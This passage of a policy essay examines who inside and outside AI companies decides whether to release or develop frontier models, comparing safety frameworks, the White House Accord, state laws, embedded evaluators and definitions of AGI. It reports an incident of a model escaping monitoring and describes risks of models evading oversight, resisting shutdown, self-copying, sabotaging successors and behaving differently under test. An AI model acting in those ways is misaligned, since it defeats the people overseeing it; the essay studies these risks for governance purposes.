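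| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (version 2.2) | Autonomous AI research and development | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Machine-learning research; misalignment | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | Advanced autonomy, including AI research | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | None; it covers cyberattack and chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes |
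| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | Automated AI research and development | Yes | No |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Loss of control | Yes | No |
| Magic, AGI Readiness Policy | AI research and development; the ability to copy itself and adapt | No | Yes |

None of the eight companies lists AGI itself as a danger, but six list the automation of AI research. Seven have conditions for halting a release and six have conditions for halting development. Most of these policies therefore have some form of the third and fourth parts of a gate, which require that someone judge the safeguards and that work stop if they fall short.

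Who responds when a model crosses a threshold is a separate question. Amazon says that its "development team" will apply the safeguards, so the people who built the model respond first. METR found accountability provisions in all twelve policies, but it includes oversight by outsiders as well as by boards in that category. A company can therefore have such a provision without giving its directors a vote.

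At OpenAI and Anthropic, managers decide on releases unless the directors overrule them, though OpenAI's safety committee may now have something close to a right of approval. If other developers do the same, frontier safety policies mostly give boards the power to block releases. The published thresholds don't show whether this is true, because they specify when someone must decide but not who.

### Thresholds for automating AI research

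Automated research is the closest most of these policies come to AGI, so it matters how a company would recognise it. OpenAI's 2023 policy put it in the category "model autonomy". A model would reach the Critical level if it could do AI research entirely by itself, for example by finding and confirming a way to get the same result with half the computing power. OpenAI warned that such a model "could set off an intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing rate.

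Version 2 made research automation a tracked category of its own and measured it differently. A model reaches High when its effect equals giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI calls the leading indicator. It also reaches Critical if, for several months, it speeds up progress so much that an improvement the size of the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. This is the lagging indicator.

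The lagging indicator would be slow to register. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shortened time for one improvement, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If "several months" means three, the company would complete about three improvements, or about 60 weeks of progress at the 2024 pace, before the indicator was met. The directors would therefore learn that research had become automated only after more than a year's worth of advances.

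The leading indicator is meant to give an earlier warning, but people could disagree about whether an agent is a "superhuman" research scientist for much the same reasons they disagree about AGI. The agent might be better than any person at writing and running experiments but worse at choosing which ones are worth running. OpenAI has helped by narrowing the question to one profession, but someone still has to make a judgement that no single test can settle.

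High is also a weak trigger in this category. A model that reaches High in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse as well as tighter security, but in self-improvement the only specific requirement is security controls, such as ones that make the model harder to steal. OpenAI reasons that this stage is a warning that should prompt heavy investment in safety before a model reaches Critical. That makes sense if there is enough time between the two levels. If research speeds up quickly, there may be little time to invest before a model reaches Critical and development has to halt.

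The speedup is also hard to measure. To know whether research is moving five times faster, OpenAI has to estimate how long the same work would have taken with 2024's tools, even though its staff, computing power and methods have changed. It makes this estimate itself, using information that outsiders do not have.

### What a list of abilities can miss

The main objection to this approach is that a company can test only for dangers it has thought of. OpenAI conceded in 2023 that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep searching for what it called unknown unknowns. In version 2, it relies on periodic reviews and the Research Categories instead.

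Those Research Categories include some of the most general abilities, such as carrying out a long series of actions without human direction, and surviving, self-copying and gaining resources while resisting shutdown. In 2023, OpenAI would have rated a model Critical if it could survive and replicate "in the wild" with minimal instruction. Since version 2, that ability on its own has had no threshold, because OpenAI considers its account of the danger too immature. OpenAI plans to start tracking the ability if a model shows it.

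Testing abilities one at a time can also hide the effect of combining them. Suppose an attack on a power company has four stages, and Larkfield requires a decision if a model succeeds at any one of them 95 per cent of the time. Its current model succeeds at each stage 70 per cent of the time, so if the stages are independent, it completes the whole attack in about 24 per cent of attempts. The next model succeeds at each stage 90 per cent of the time and completes the attack in about 66 per cent. The success rate for the whole attack nearly triples without triggering the rule, because the model is still below 95 per cent at every stage.

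Larkfield could fix this by testing the whole attack, and OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds refer to complete operations. That works for combinations the testers have imagined. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its categories were likely to interact. Version 2 gives the example of a model good at both hacking and long independent work, which might get around the company's monitoring and so compromise its ability to track every other risk.

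The Hugging Face break-in shows that a list can contain the right ability and still fail if safeguards depend on someone correctly estimating how much of that ability a model has. Hacking was on OpenAI's list, so the break-in does not prove the objection. Constantin says the monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

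OpenAI responded with a rule that depends less on such estimates. It now requires monitoring during all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as an earlier model called Sol. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent more computing power. The Sol threshold appears closer to a trigger based on overall ability than to one based on a particular danger.

### Research automation as a substitute for AGI

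Supporters of capability thresholds can reply that research automation is a proxy for general ability. AI research requires planning, programming, judgement and persistence, so a model that can do it alone will probably be good at much else. Automated research could also produce all the other abilities. If a developer has overlooked some danger but its model cannot do much research, people still control how quickly that danger arrives. OpenAI similarly warns in version 2 that faster research could produce new capabilities and risks faster than its current oversight could identify them.

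This is a good reply if the purpose of the gate is to prevent a sudden catastrophe. If AI systems learn to do AI research before they can do most other jobs, it also gives a company an earlier warning than an AGI rule would. AI research may be easier to automate than many kinds of work because it happens on computers and its results are often quick to measure.

However, the substitute fails if the order is reversed. Larkfield's 130-project model is excellent at office work but poor at research, so it would stay below every threshold in OpenAI's framework. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the special decision is for. Someone who worries mainly about weapons, cyberattacks and runaway research can let the model through. Someone who thinks a company should pause before replacing much of the work that people do would want a decision, but OpenAI's criteria deliberately exclude such gradual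 changes because their harm is neither immediate nor clearly impossible to remedy. To require a decision in that case, a company would need either an AGI rule or a longer list of capabilities. Meta's policy has neither a research threshold nor any other trigger close to general ability, so the reply does not apply to it.

OpenAI has begun to supplement its list with more general measures. Its Frontier Governance Framework includes three tiers for loss of control, which means that people cannot reliably direct, change or shut down a model. At the top tier, a model is "superior to the most expert humans in executing most complex projects", can work alone for long periods and can hide its behaviour so well that monitoring cannot rule out an escape from human control. That description is broader than any threshold in the Preparedness Framework and close to many definitions of AGI, although it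 also requires the ability to evade monitoring. OpenAI describes the tiers as exploratory, except for the risks of self-improvement.

Altman and Brockman go further in their proposal for shared limits. According to InfoCom, they argue that people could lose control even of a system that fully shared human intentions, if its abilities went far beyond what people could understand. This is a direct objection to capability lists, though the company they lead has one of the best-known lists.

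Their suggested measure, perplexity, is meant to be general. A model with a perplexity of eight is roughly as uncertain about the next piece of text as someone choosing among eight equally likely options, and a lower figure means better prediction across whatever the test text covers. But Pachocki acknowledged that laboratories cannot easily compare their scores and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models could have the same score even if one solves much harder problems because it has learned to reason for longer. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code. For now, a general measure could supplement tests of particular abilities but not replace them.

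### Who could decide when a model reaches a threshold

Capability thresholds tend to shift decisions towards executives because they apply so often. OpenAI's rules require an assessment of every frontier model the company plans to release, and of some updates. Part-time directors who tried to rule on all of these would probably start approving them as a matter of routine.

But a company does not have to treat every threshold alike. Larkfield could let its chief executive decide on models that reach High and require a board vote for any that reach Critical. This would keep the rare, important vote that supporters of an AGI rule want, while giving the directors the more precise question of whether the safeguards against a particular danger were good enough. An outside laboratory could help them answer much of it.

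OpenAI's framework does not make this distinction, although it defines Critical as the level at which a model creates a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". It also does not reserve changes to the thresholds for the board. OpenAI must present material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework to the board's safety committee "for oversight", which is weaker than asking the committee to approve them. If Larkfield wanted its directors' vote to constrain managers, it would also have to give the directors control over the definition of Critical. Otherwise, managers who expected to lose the vote could raise the threshold instead.

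## The view that a company should not decide alone

Even if Larkfield's directors controlled the definition of Critical, everyone with a say in the decision would still work for Larkfield or owe it a duty. Some critics think this is the main flaw in any internal approval gate. They think approval by the managers or the board should not be enough without the consent of somebody outside the company.

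### Why an outsider might need a key

The people who would suffer most of the harm have no part in the decision. Directors may consider harm to outsiders, but outsiders cannot require them to.

Not For Private Gain makes a version of this argument when it questions where the loyalty of OpenAI's directors lies. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, went further when he sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". If these allegations are right, the fault lies in pressures that a vote by the company's own directors might not remove.

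In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all. He calls a race among a few unencumbered companies for market share and investors' money "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". His criticism includes Anthropic, which he describes as winning that race.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks more acute. OpenAI's framework already allows for such pressure with a clause that lets the company lower its requirements after a competitor's release.

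Competition can lead even a conscientious board to release a dangerous model. Suppose a rival is about to release a model as dangerous as Larkfield's, with a 1 in 200 chance of a trillion-dollar disaster. Larkfield's directors count the damage to outsiders, so they put the expected loss from releasing at $5.5 billion, as in the earlier example. If the rival waits, a three-month delay costs Larkfield $2 billion, so the directors wait. If the rival releases, customers leave and the delay costs Larkfield $6 billion, so the directors release too. The rival's directors face the same choice. Both boards may therefore release, though both would prefer that everybody waited, because neither can be sure what the other will do. Better directors would not solve this problem, but somebody with the power to inspect both companies, or to bind them, might.

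Requiring a second approval also catches mistakes. Suppose Larkfield's board wrongly approves one dangerous model in five, and an outside panel errs equally often. If their errors are unrelated, both will approve only one dangerous model in 25. The drawback is more wrong refusals. If each rejects one safe model in ten, together they will reject nearly one in five. If the panel works from the same management reports as the board, it will tend to make the same mistakes, and most of the benefit will disappear.

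### Proposals for a public or international decider

Amodei had proposed a government veto before he wrote about pacing. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared advanced models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before anyone may fly them commercially. Under his plan, a qualified third party would have to test any model above a set amount of computing power for risks from cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block the release or reverse it. The testers might be a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

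This proposal has all four parts of an approval gate, but its consequence applies only to release. A company could still train the model and use it internally, where automated research would happen.

Amodei's September essay added a three-step plan. Companies would first admit outside evaluators. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones where they could verify compliance. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for safety research.

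In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation to put some of this into law, including "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over the building of its successors. Amodei still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Other proposals, including Hastings-Woodhouse's expert board for a government project, would take more of the decision away from companies. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with authority to inspect the most powerful AI projects, require audits and restrict deployment. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis went further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). They proposed a moratorium on advanced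 AI development everywhere except at a single international body, which would take the decision away from companies entirely.

Governments have not come close to this. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which officials can examine advanced models before release, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. OpenAI took part before it released Astra. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports Brockman's account that the government asked for no changes. But the scheme expressly disclaims "preclearance", so the lack of objections was not approval. The European Commission can evaluate models itself, but only once they are on the market.

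A requirement for international approval looks further off. Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and shut the country out of global governance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The United States and China did agree in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which can limit the damage from an accident but gives neither government a say in what the other's companies build.

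### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The administration now officially uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and a federal definition is to follow.

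Companies that train and deploy frontier models should, under the Accord, set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
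3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

The fourth layer gives directors no vote on any system. They learn when a control has failed and make sure it is repaired, which is more than receiving a report but much less than approving a release. Larkfield could start using an AGI-class system on a Monday, tell its committee that Friday, and still comply. The Accord provides two parts of an approval gate, evidence and people to read it, but it has no trigger and no point at which work must stop.

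The Accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Business Standard points out that they did not agree on a common auditor or a single way of testing. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) also questions the Accord's reach, since the wording covers companies "deploying" frontier models as well as those training them. That could include many buyers, but only six companies have signed.

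CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists deadlines the signatories accepted at a meeting with administration officials on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards. The board committee's deadline is the least firm, since the companies "will aim to" have it meet by the end of January. That meeting is to review compliance with the Accord, not to approve the companies' next models.

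### What the law requires inside a company

Legislators have been firmer than the White House, but they too have mostly left the decision with the developer. The table compares three American state laws with the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Rule | Named decider | Written policy | Outside check | Reports to officials | Date |
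|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | None | Published | No audit required | Serious incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | None | Published | No audit required | Serious incidents, within 72 hours | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | None known | Published | Safety audit | Serious incidents | Passed in early 2026 |
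| EU code, safety chapter | None, but companies must assign responsibility for oversight | Sent to the EU's AI Office | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Serious incidents; a report on each model | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 |

The main duties in the California and New York laws apply to developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more, according to Lawfare. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the New York law's start date.

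SB 53 comes closest to regulating the decision itself. A large developer's published framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively internally. The framework must also describe the internal governance that ensures people follow it. The law does not specify who must decide, but a company that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

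This gives a reserved matter some legal force, but only if a company chooses to put it in writing. If Larkfield's framework required a board vote before anyone used an AGI-class system, managers who skipped the vote would expose the company to a penalty. They could propose deleting the requirement, but Larkfield would then have to publish the new text and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

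Signatories of the EU code take on more detailed duties. They must define in advance what level of risk they will accept, and must not continue developing or releasing a model whose risks exceed that level. They must also divide responsibility much as in the three lines of defence, with part of the board, such as a risk committee, overseeing the rest. As in the Accord, the directors oversee the process and the company judges whether its own risks are acceptable.

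Outside rules can still change which risks a company assesses, even though European officials, for example, could not decide whether OpenAI should release a model. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. But the governance document it published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements covers "harmful manipulation", evidently because that is one of the four risks the EU code requires every signatory to assess.

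Audits are the newest requirement. Crowell & Moring highlight Illinois for requiring them and note that California has since created a process for validating AI auditors. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would combine internal risk management and corporate governance with independent evaluation. An audit usually checks whether a company kept its promises, so its value depends on how much the company promised.

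### Embedded evaluators

Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that this is too late because a model can do harm while only the developer's staff are using it, for example by sabotaging its successor. Much also depends on things that no test of the model can reveal, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo points out that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

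Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work inside the company instead. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in September and compared them to the government supervisors who sit inside some banks. Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment with "employee-like access". By mid-November the two companies had announced these arrangements:

| Evaluator | Host | Work | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
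| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams; publishes without approval |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Accenture (through its AI business, Faculty) | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Early stage; Anthropic pays for the work |
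| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own safety controls or their successors' | Six staff for four months |
| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run | Two separate assessments |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

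METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the material and report their conclusions. Evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and that METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it hides. Both companies had earlier sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish.

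OpenAI has agreed to less. Apollo's staff may examine particular claims about particular models over agreed periods, and may speak to employees whom OpenAI has authorised. If another employee approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that OpenAI may withhold information for security, feasibility or intellectual property reasons, but agreed not to do so merely because the information is unflattering. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that "Nobody has access to internal Slack". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people,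 and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable work but has not met Altman's pledge. His judgment seems right, because an employee who could talk only to approved colleagues would not have ordinary employee access. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the evaluators stress that they may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. This right partly makes up for the restricted access, since readers should at least know which questions went unanswered.

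None of the published terms gives an evaluator the power to stop a training run, an internal deployment or a release. Evaluators inspect, ask questions and publish, which improves the evidence at the gate but leaves the decision with the company. The comparison with banks fails here, because a bank supervisor works for a public authority that can order the bank to change its conduct, whereas METR is a nonprofit that is on the premises because Anthropic invited it. METR's influence comes from what others do with its reports. Directors could read a report before voting, and a prosecutor or an investor could use it afterwards.

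### Objections to an outside decider

Outsiders may know too little to decide well. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects such a team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents and to miss problems in areas it has no time to examine. Officials would start with even less information. Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, which is one reason he supported only transparency laws until 2026.

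Government oversight can also be too slow. Congress can take several years to act, and a regulator that needed six months to assess each model would still be assessing one when the next came out. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, proposes that companies agree on voluntary standards while legislators work. But competitors who agree to slow down may break competition law, and Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination on pace. Voluntary standards therefore probably need government backing to last, and that backing would face the same delay.

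Officials could also abuse their power by holding back a company that had offended them or approving a favoured one too easily. Amodei would limit the power to the four risks he names and add safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Those limits address a government that blocks too much, but a government could also press for a release because it feared falling behind a foreign rival. Trump has said that "Whoever wins AI wins". Requiring the government's approval as well as the company's helps in that case only if the company can still refuse.

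Letting companies choose their own evaluators avoids political control but creates a conflict of interest. Anthropic picked Accenture, with which it already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that nobody should assess a developer with which they have other significant business. Anthropic's own criteria rule out evaluators who hold its shares. A public fund, or a regulator that assigned evaluators to companies, would reduce the conflict further but give officials more influence.

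The hardest objection to answer is that no outside body has an agreed test of readiness. OpenAI and Microsoft once arranged for an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI, but the panel's job was to settle commercial rights, and a finding that a system is AGI would not show that a company was ready to use it. Without an agreed test, an outside body could apply the company's own criteria, which would leave the company in control of the standard. If it used its own judgement instead, a developer whose model it refused would not know what to fix.

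## Can AGI be defined precisely enough for a decision to depend on it?

A board voting on AGI, or a regulator approving it, would first need to know whether a system was AGI. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...", which looks measurable because it refers to work rather than to understanding or consciousness. The newsletter article *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (Tech Trenches, 2026) argues that people could check this definition "because it pointed at payroll".

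Anyone applying the Charter's definition would have to decide which work counts, which people the system must beat, what it may cost, how much supervision it may have and who does the measuring, because the Charter doesn't specify any of these. Payroll records would not be enough to settle them.

### The choices the Charter leaves open

"Most economically valuable work" could mean most tasks, most jobs, most hours or most wages. An estate agent's job includes writing listings, which software can do, and showing buyers round a house, which it cannot. A company that counts tasks would include the listings in the software's total, while one that counts whole jobs would include nothing until the software could also show the house. Physical work creates a similar problem on a larger scale. The Charter's definition is not limited to intellectual work, so it includes the work of builders, nurses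 and cooks, which many definitions of AGI leave out.

The total also changes as AI improves. Suppose a country pays $100 billion in wages, and AI becomes better than people at work that accounts for $60 billion of that. Competition then pushes the price of that work down to $10 billion. People still earn the other $40 billion, so AI now outperforms them at only a fifth of the economically valuable work, although it can do everything it could before. A company can avoid this by measuring against the economy of a fixed year, much as OpenAI compares the speed of its research with 2024.

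The choice of which humans to compare a system with matters as much. Most people cannot draft a merger agreement or wire a house. A system could therefore do better than the average adult at almost every job, yet worse than the average practitioner of each one.

"Outperform" might refer to quality, speed or cost. According to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, OpenAI said its model Astra could do a job search in 2 minutes 51 seconds that would take a person five hours. That is about 100 times faster, but it does not show whether the search was as good or what it cost. Better models can also cost more. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites a finding by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, that Astra cost about 75 per cent more per task than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on general intelligence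 tests. A system that wrote better contracts than lawyers at three times the price would outperform them on quality but would not put many of them out of work.

Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* treats autonomy as a separate half of the definition, because a system could be good at many kinds of work and still need a person to direct every step. The Charter does not specify how autonomous a system must be to count as "highly" autonomous. If a model drafts a contract in four minutes and a lawyer spends two hours checking it, the company could call the model autonomous because nobody helped it write, or supervised because nobody would sign the contract without the check.

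Someone also has to run the tests, and whoever chooses the tools can largely determine the result, as Larkfield's scores of 94 and 106 suggested.

### How these choices move the date

Suppose Larkfield builds a new model every year for four years and tests each on its 200 projects. Graders compare the model's work with a professional's, and "most" means more than 100 wins. The table shows how many projects each model wins under four readings of the Charter.

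| What the model must do | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat an average professional, with a person correcting its mistakes | 104 | 150 | 180 | 194 |
| Beat an average professional without help | 62 | 106 | 148 | 176 |
| Beat a professional in the top tenth without help | 20 | 54 | 104 | 150 |
| Beat a professional in the top tenth without help and for less money | 12 | 38 | 88 | 131 |

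The models are the same in every row, but AGI arrives in year 1 on the loosest reading and in year 4 on the strictest. If Larkfield also counts physical work, AGI does not arrive in these four years. If office projects account for 40 per cent of the country's wages and the models can do nothing else, even 194 wins out of 200 would cover only about 39 per cent of the work.

All of these readings are consistent with the Charter's wording. A board that adopted the strictest would vote three years later than a board that adopted the loosest, and by then customers would have used three generations of models that the second board had treated as AGI.

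### The clause in Microsoft's contract

For nearly seven years, a commercial agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft worth billions of dollars depended on the term "AGI". Willison traced its history through OpenAI's announcements. In July 2019, when Microsoft first invested, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI. The only public definition of AGI was the one in OpenAI's Charter.

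The companies later adopted a more concrete test. In December 2024, The Information, a technology news site, reported on a 2023 agreement that neither company had disclosed. Under it, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which was about $100 billion according to the documents.

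The profit test replaced a vague phrase with a number, but that number did not measure how capable the system was. A company could make $100 billion from a fairly simple system with a billion paying users, or lose money on a highly capable one that it gave away. The test was also less objective than it looked, because judging a system's ability to generate profits would have required someone to forecast sales, prices and costs before the money came in.

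OpenAI (2025) announced another version in October. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Once it did, Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft would also lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods at that point, or in 2030 if that came first. It would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. The announcement did not name the panel's members or describe the test they would apply.

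In February 2026 the two companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, had not changed. They had not published the definition, so outsiders could not learn from the statement what would count as AGI.

Two months later, on 27 April, the companies announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 and would no longer be exclusive. Willison and the technology site The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

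While the clause lasted, it gave OpenAI a financial reason to interpret "AGI" broadly and Microsoft a reason to interpret it narrowly. Suppose OpenAI earned $50 billion a year and owed Microsoft a tenth of it. If the panel verified AGI a year sooner, OpenAI would save $5 billion. Microsoft would lose that income but recover about $1.35 billion through the value of its roughly 27 per cent stake in OpenAI, leaving it $3.65 billion worse off before counting the loss of exclusivity.

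On the evidence in Larkfield's table, OpenAI could sincerely argue for year 1 and Microsoft for year 4, and each could hire respected experts who agreed. An independent panel was a sensible way to settle such a dispute only if its members had a more precise standard than the one the companies were arguing about.

The April agreement removed this conflict and the need to verify a claim of AGI. Tech Trenches notes that OpenAI's president welcomed the "AGI era" 129 days later, but it doesn't treat the timing as proof of a motive, which seems right. The agreement did make the claim much easier to make, because it no longer affected any payment and no panel would examine it.

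### Attempts at a measurable definition

Researchers have tried to make the choices that the Charter leaves open. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can do. Its scale for general systems compares their performance on most cognitive tasks with that of increasingly capable people.

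| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3. Expert | As good as the top 10 per cent of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | As good as the top 1 per cent |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everybody |

The researchers answered several questions the Charter had left open. They excluded physical work, compared systems from level 2 up with people who have the relevant skill, and treated autonomy separately, because people can choose to supervise a capable system closely. They rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as Emerging AGI and thought no general system had yet reached Competent. But they left others to build the test for assigning levels, so nobody could have used the scale to settle a dispute about a particular model.

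Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had shown employees its own five-level scale: chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems about as well as a person with a doctorate, agents that can act for a user over several days, "innovators" that help invent things, and systems that can do the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI told its staff that it was at the first level and close to the second. The scale describes what a system is for, which helps in planning products, but the report gave no thresholds for reaching each level. People could therefore disagree about whether a system was an innovator, just as they disagree about AGI.

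*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, has the most detailed scoring system. It defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The score covers ten abilities, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, each worth 10 per cent. The list is based on a theory that psychologists use to design intelligence tests. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories.

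Although these scores are easy to compare over time, a single score is hard to interpret. A system that could not store new long-term memories but had perfect marks for everything else would score 90 per cent, yet it could not do most jobs unaided because it would forget by the next day what colleagues had explained. The scores also depend on the choice to weight all ten parts equally. If storing new memories had counted for a third of the marks and the other nine parts had shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would have scored about 42 per cent.

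Two other tests measure parts of the idea without claiming to define it. OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, which makes it the OpenAI test closest to the Charter's phrase. But each task is a single assignment, and a job also involves following up on last month's work and knowing whom to ask. ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, puts an AI agent in a game-like environment where it must discover the rules and the goal without instructions. Human testers solve essentially all of these environments, so the test compares how efficiently people and machines learn something unfamiliar.

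### GPT-6 Astra under three definitions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Days earlier, Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told a podcast that AGI was "at best" a very poorly defined term. Formosa Deportiva quotes him as adding, "I was going to say it's like an irrelevant marketing term."

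The Charter's definition is the natural one to try first, since it belongs to the company that made the claim. In OpenAI's results, Astra scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks. On AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a business process with several steps, it scored 41.4 per cent, compared with 13.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also beat Sol on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, by 72.6 per cent to 65.7, and took roughly 40 minutes per task to Sol's 75.

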